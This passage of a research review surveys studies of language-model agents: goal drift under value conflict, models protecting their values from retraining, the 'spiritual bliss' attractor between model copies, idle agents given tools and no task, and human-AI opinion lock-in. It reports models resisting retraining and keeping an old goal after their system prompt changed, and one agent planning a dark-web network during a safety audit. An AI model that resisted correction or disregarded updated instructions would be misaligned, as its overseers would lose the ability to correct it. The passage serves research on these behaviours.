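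The effect depended on the task. In a simulated emergency room, where models were instructed to put insured patients first, most recovered well after taking over from GPT-4o mini. They were under pressure to treat the sickest patients first, so an agent with a perfect score had followed an order that many people would want it to question. Low drift shows that a model firmly obeys its prompt, which may conflict with the values it learned in training. *Asymmetric Goal Drift in Coding Agents Under Value Conflict* (2026) found that coding agents broke some instructions much more readily than others, and listed the model's values, outside pressure and the length of the record among the factors.

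Agents may also stop too soon without adopting another goal. In *Push Your Agent*, Cai, Zhu and colleagues (2026) asked coding agents to collect a fixed number of distinct items, which a separate program checked. Agents built on Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4 completed many of the tasks that required 50 items, but only three out of nine in each condition when the tasks required 100. They could do each step, so they lacked the persistence that Boyden thought a self-improving machine would need.

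These results are hard to compare because, as *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control* (2026) points out, testers have no agreed way to tell drift from sensible adaptation. An agent that changes its priorities after learning something new may be serving its original goal better.

### Goal preservation or learned habit

In the argument for goal preservation, an agent predicts what it would do with different goals and rejects the change because its present goals would be less likely to be achieved. Most of the stability in these experiments has simpler explanations. For example, the political preferences that Liu and colleagues could not remove survived because of how the training worked, not because the models chose to keep them.

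Tice and colleagues' question about successors comes closer, because the reason given for the misaligned option is to preserve the model's purpose. But changing about 1% of a model's training data cut misaligned choices from 45% to 9% on questions with matching training documents, and from 40% to 6% on the others. The models seem largely to have learned from their training data what an AI would do in such a situation. They could still have a real goal, since a machine could pick one up from stories and then plan to protect it.

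Menon and colleagues ran a test that helps to distinguish deliberate protection of a goal from habit. An agent pursued profit for 15 steps, and the researchers then changed the goal in its system prompt to cutting emissions. Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 consistently kept pursuing profit, while the version of Sonnet that reasons before acting usually switched to the new goal. Habit is the better explanation, because an agent that was deliberately protecting a goal should do so at least as well with more time to think.

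Some models have also acted to protect their values from retraining without being instructed to. This is the strongest candidate for goal preservation because it seems to depend on a prediction about the model's own future. Researchers could test it by offering a model retraining with different effects. An agent of the kind Omohundro described would resist a change to its values, welcome one that only made it faster, and accept some risk to its values for a large enough gain. If the behaviour were a learned habit, it would depend more on how closely the scenario resembled the model's training text, and would weaken if researchers described the same stakes in unfamiliar terms. Repeating the test on a capable model that had never read about AIs resisting retraining would show how much of the behaviour came from reading about it.

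## Observations of models and people in long-running loops

A language model's behaviour can drift even while its weights stay fixed, because everything it writes becomes part of the input for what it writes next. For example, in the 2025 system card (safety report) for Claude Opus 4, Anthropic described connecting two copies of the model and telling them little more than that they had complete freedom.

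Anthropic analysed 200 conversations between two copies of the same model, each 30 turns long. In 90% to 100% of them, the copies soon began discussing consciousness and their own existence. They then thanked each other profusely, and by turn 30 most conversations had turned to cosmic unity or a collective consciousness, often with Sanskrit words, emoji or blank space. One conversation contained 2,725 spiral emoji. Anthropic called this a "spiritual bliss" attractor, a state that the conversations tended to enter and stay in, and said it had not intentionally trained the model to behave this way.

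The state also appeared in automated safety tests, where the model had a specific task or role. About 13% of those conversations reached it within 50 turns. In one, where an auditor was trying to provoke dangerous behaviour, the model began by planning a network on the dark web and finished with short verses about emptiness.

When the two copies could end the conversation, they usually did so after about seven turns. By then they had discussed consciousness and thanked each other, but the bliss had not begun. The attractor may therefore arise partly because a program kept prompting them for another message after the conversation had reached a natural end.

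### Where other models end up

Ko and Geiping (2026), in *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations*, looked for attractors in other models. They ran 20-turn debates on 20 controversial topics, with one speaker supporting a claim and the other opposing it. The speakers were copies of the same model in some debates and different models in others. They also cite a figure of over 90% for the bliss state, but Anthropic's figure was for talk about consciousness.

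Ko and Geiping used a program to turn each reply into a list of 384 numbers representing its content, then subtracted the average for the topic. For each model, they calculated a separation score by dividing the average squared distance between its final replies in the debates and those of the nearest other model by the spread of its own final replies. The scores ranged from 1.50 for Nemotron to 4.08 for Gemini Flash.

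Ko and Geiping count any score above 1 as separation, but that threshold is too low. Suppose two models each end half their debates at 0 and half at 2. The models don't differ in where they end, but the average squared distance between their endpoints is 2 and the spread of each is 1, so the score is 2. Four of the eight models scored below 2.

The other checks are more convincing. Debates between copies of the same model started in a shared region and, over the turns, moved apart towards a region typical of each model. The pattern remained when Ko and Geiping gave both speakers a neutral role instead of a side to defend, and when they repeated some of the debates with three random seeds.

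When two different models debated, their endpoints were on average 24% closer together than when each debated a copy of itself. GPT-4.1 nano moved about 67% of the way towards its partner's usual endpoint, while Claude Haiku moved only 27%. Claude Haiku often commented on the conversation itself, and its partners began to do the same. Most models also moved a long way in directions unrelated to their partner's usual endpoint, so they did not simply compromise. In a team of agents, one resistant model might still determine how the whole group behaves.

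Lopez-Sola, Chandaria and Laukkonen (2026), in *Worldviews in Large Language Models*, tested which models reach the bliss state. They had copies of seven models exchange 60 messages, starting from "Hello!". Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite, DeepSeek V4 Flash and Qwen3 235B entered it in the first half of the conversation and stayed there. Grok 4.3, GPT-4.1 nano and Claude Haiku 4.5 mostly did not.

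The bliss state therefore occurs in more than one company's models, but it isn't universal. The instructions may have encouraged it, since they invited the models to explore any direction "that calls to you". Claude Sonnet 4.5, one of the models that reached the state, also judged which conversations counted as bliss.

### Why the conversations drift

The leading explanation, which Ko and Geiping credit to the writer Scott Alexander, is that each copy has a slight bias towards warmth and answers its partner's warmth with a little more. If every reply were 10% warmer than the last, warmth would almost double after seven replies and grow about 17-fold after 30. This fits the gradual build-up Anthropic saw and the absence of bliss in conversations that ended early.

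The evidence for this explanation is still indirect. When Ko and Geiping gave both speakers a neutral role, each model's opinions settled at a typical level, whereas they should have kept getting more extreme if conversations amplified every small bias. Amplification also doesn't explain why models from four companies arrive at spiritual themes in particular, or why Claude Haiku 4.5 behaves so differently from Claude Sonnet 4.5. Ko and Geiping describe the phenomenon as poorly understood.

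A direct test would be to rewrite each message in a flat tone before passing it on. If reflected warmth drives the drift, this should stop it. Starting some conversations in a gloomy tone would show whether the loop amplifies its starting tone or moves toward bliss anyway.

### What a conversation leaves behind

None of these conversations changed the models' weights. A new conversation starts without the old messages, so the drift disappears. This makes a conversational attractor much easier to escape than the lock-in that repeated retraining can cause.

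An attractor does not show that a model has a goal, since water collects at the bottom of a valley without trying to get there. If Claude Opus 4 had been trying to reach bliss, the copies that could end their conversations should have continued until they reached it, but they usually ended them before then.

A long conversation can still affect a model's behavior while the text remains in its input. Lopez-Sola and colleagues placed finished dialogues before survey questions and found that models became more likely to endorse moral relativism and the idea that nature is conscious. The models also gave safe answers more often when asked for hazardous scientific information. This improvement was larger after dialogues that ended in bliss, but most of those dialogues came from different models than the rest. A dialogue about arithmetic also made harmful requests to DeepSeek V4 Flash less successful,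 so the spiritual content may have mattered little.

The drift can outlast a conversation if an agent saves notes for its next session, or if developers train a later model on the transcripts. Training does not necessarily strengthen the drift. In Roe and colleagues' chains of models, the bliss trait usually held steady or faded, except under some preference training.

For a self-improving machine, the more immediate danger is that work stalls. If each long session independently had a 13% chance of drifting off task, the chance of completing ten in a row without drift would be about 25%. A program that detected the drift could restart the session, provided it did not rely on the drifting conversation to measure progress.

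### Agents with tools and no task

Boyden's superintelligence stops working because it concludes that work is pointless. Several studies have given agents time and tools but no task, which is a rough test of whether current models would also stop.

Szeider (2025), in *What Do LLM Agents Do When Left Alone?*, gave six models a memory store and a way to message a human operator, and told them they could do what they wanted. Each model had three runs of ten cycles, and at the end of each cycle the agent wrote a note that became its input for the next.

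None of the 18 agents sat idle. Seven took up projects, four ran experiments on themselves, and seven philosophized about their own nature. One agent built on OpenAI's o3 studied how ants find routes, proposed an algorithm in which "negative pheromones" mark bad paths, and wrote a simulation of it. It could not run the code, so it looked for bugs by reasoning through the steps. An agent built on Gemini 2.5 Pro predicted what it would do first in its next cycle, got it wrong, and designed a better experiment.

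What the agents chose to do depended strongly on the model. All six runs with GPT-5 and o3 produced projects, and all three with Claude Opus 4.1 produced philosophy. No agent asked for more capabilities or tried to keep running after its session. This is only weak evidence that the models lack a spontaneous urge to become more capable, because the agents had few tools and ran for only ten cycles.

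A larger study found much less activity. In *Read and Ignore*, Kozachek and Srivastava (2026) gave ten models, most of them small or old by the standards of late 2026, access to folders of realistic public-service records. One folder held a city's budget proposals, and another held a hospital's staffing plans. The records contained problems the models could fix, such as overdue reviews and missing data. The models could read and write files, run code, or declare themselves finished. In 1,800 runs, their instructions contained no task, only a line such as "Do what you want."

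| State of the run when it ended | Share of runs |
|---|---|
| No file written, and the agent was still going when it reached the limit | 80.3% |
| No file written, and the agent read the records and then stopped | 2.7% |
| Only generic or trivial files | 6.3% |
| At least one useful file, with nothing that contradicted the records | 9.3% |
| At least one file that contradicted the records | 1.4% |

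The agents read the records in 97% of these runs, but they often reread the same files until they reached the limit of 50 turns. With something to work on, they produced a file or set themselves a task in 18.7% of runs, compared with 16.0% in a nearly empty folder, a difference that could be due to chance. The most productive model, Apertus-8B, mostly wrote filler.

These agents were able to work but stayed idle because they had no task, which is a different cause from the one Boyden imagined. In 32% of runs the agent wrote that it needed an instruction, while in fewer than 1% it gave a reason for leaving the files as they were. When Kozachek and Srivastava asked for a short summary of the files, the agent produced something in 86% of runs, though it read the records first in only half of them. Some idle agents might have asked for a task, but they had no way to contact a person, so the study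 counted those runs as inactive.

Szeider's agents may have been busier because their instructions told them to choose what to explore and the program asked for a new plan after every cycle. They were also more capable models, and Szeider counted text as activity, whereas Kozachek and Srivastava mostly looked for files. Capability probably matters. When Kozachek and Srivastava told agents to look at the files and see what needed doing, Claude Sonnet 4.5 worked on at least one planted problem in 87% of runs, while most other models rarely did. But in 35% of its runs it also wrote a file that contradicted the records.

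Training may discourage models from acting without a task. *Look Before You Leap* (2026) gave agents up to 100 steps to explore an unfamiliar environment and found that open-source models explored little. It suggests that rewarding task completion teaches models narrow habits at the expense of exploration. Agents in *OpenLife* (2026) ran for longer, talking to people and to one another in an open online world. They developed distinct voices and social roles but still started little on their own. *OpenLife* attributes this lack of initiative to both inadequate software for sustained work and a world that gave the agents almost no way to earn money.

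If a model doesn't start on its own, a developer can prompt it with a single line of text, or with a program that repeats the line forever. This motivation lasts as long as the program runs. It meets Boyden's requirement that a machine should want to build motivation into its successor only if the successor inherits the program too.

### Loops that include people

Boyden worried about people as well as machines. In MIT Technology Review, he used the term "societal fixed point" for a society that keeps itself in the same state. Chatbots could create one if people absorbed ideas from them and repeated those ideas in their own writing, which then became training data for the next chatbot.

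Qiu, He and colleagues (2025), in *The Lock-in Hypothesis*, modelled this loop mathematically. A group of people and one AI try to estimate an unknown number. Each person takes noisy measurements and also listens to the AI, which learns from what all the people believe. Everyone makes the same mistake of treating the AI's belief as independent evidence, although it partly repeats their own. The group settles on a false answer if

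(N − 1) × λ₁ × λ₂ > 1

where N − 1 is the number of people, λ₁ is the weight the AI gives to each person's belief, and λ₂ is the weight each person gives to the AI's. With 100 people and both weights at 0.09, the product is 0.81 and everyone eventually finds the true value. With both at 0.11, it is 1.21, and the group becomes ever more confident in a wrong one.

Each pass through the loop multiplies the weight of the recycled evidence by this product, while new measurements add evidence at a steady rate. Above the threshold, the old evidence soon outweighs the new. Errors in the earliest measurements then largely determine the final answer, so the model shows path-dependence as well as lock-in.

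The threshold is easy to reach with many users only if the AI's weight on each person stays constant as the group grows. If the AI averages its users' beliefs, λ₁ is 1/(N − 1) and the product equals λ₂. Lock-in then requires people to give the AI's belief more weight than its stated certainty justifies. The model also leaves out fact-checking and anything the AI learns from sources other than its users.

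Qiu and colleagues next simulated the loop in ordinary language. One hundred agents, all running on GPT-4.1 nano, started with opinions taken from a Reddit debating forum. In each round, an "authority" running on the same model summarised everyone's views, and the agents updated their own in response. On all four topics, the group converged near one end of the opinion scale.

This shows that such a loop can produce agreement, but the agents were poor substitutes for people. They had instructions about how much to trust the authority and received no new evidence from the world. GPT-4.1 nano also yielded to its partners more than any other model in Ko and Geiping's debates, so the convergence may partly reflect that model's tendencies.

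### Evidence from real conversations

Qiu and colleagues looked for evidence about real people in WildChat, a record of about 838,000 conversations that 167,000 people had with ChatGPT models over a year. They arranged the concepts in these conversations in a tree and measured how far apart the concepts in users' messages were. Two dog breeds, for example, share a small branch and so are closer together than a dog breed and a tax law. The main analysis covered concepts related to morality, politics or religion.

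The diversity of these concepts fell over time in conversations with GPT-4 but rose in conversations with GPT-3.5 Turbo. The slope of the diversity trend fell at each of the three dates when the site switched to a new version of a model. Among the most active 1% of users, all six measures showed a loss of diversity after new versions arrived, but only two of these results were statistically significant, and the result for the main measure was not.

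A change in trend at a version switch is some evidence that the new version caused it, because most other influences on users change gradually. But a new version differs from the old one in its abilities and style as well as its training data, and any of these could change what people ask about. The analysis also covers only half of the loop, because it relates new models to what users wrote but doesn't measure whether users' earlier messages changed the models. And people's messages are an imperfect guide to their beliefs, since someone who finds a chatbot useful for one kind of question may ask more questions of that kind.

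Qiu and colleagues say they don't know why diversity fell, and they recommend randomised experiments. Even if the fall were clear, establishing a societal fixed point would also require evidence that the decline ends in a stable state that people find hard to leave. One year of messages is too short to provide that evidence.

*How LLMs Distort Our Written Language* (2026) reports randomised trials in which language models made people's writing more alike and influenced the views they expressed. According to *Doom Researching* (2026), a meta-analysis of 19 studies found a small loss of diversity when people used AI. However, *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Monoculture* (2026) found that shared AI tools can standardise how people express and assemble solutions without necessarily narrowing the strategies they try.

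According to *The social consequences of AI delegation* (2026), no one has yet studied how people's more uniform work affects the next model and, through it, people again. Some experiments suggest that people could slow such a loop. *LLM Multi-Agent Systems Are Vulnerable to Herding and Runaway Cascades* (2026) describes earlier work in which groups revised one another's stories. AI-only groups lost diversity, while mixed groups of people and AIs kept a better balance between diversity and creativity. Boyden had called for design rules that would steer people away from dead ends. One candidate is to keep people among the contributors, at least while their ideas don't all come from the same models.
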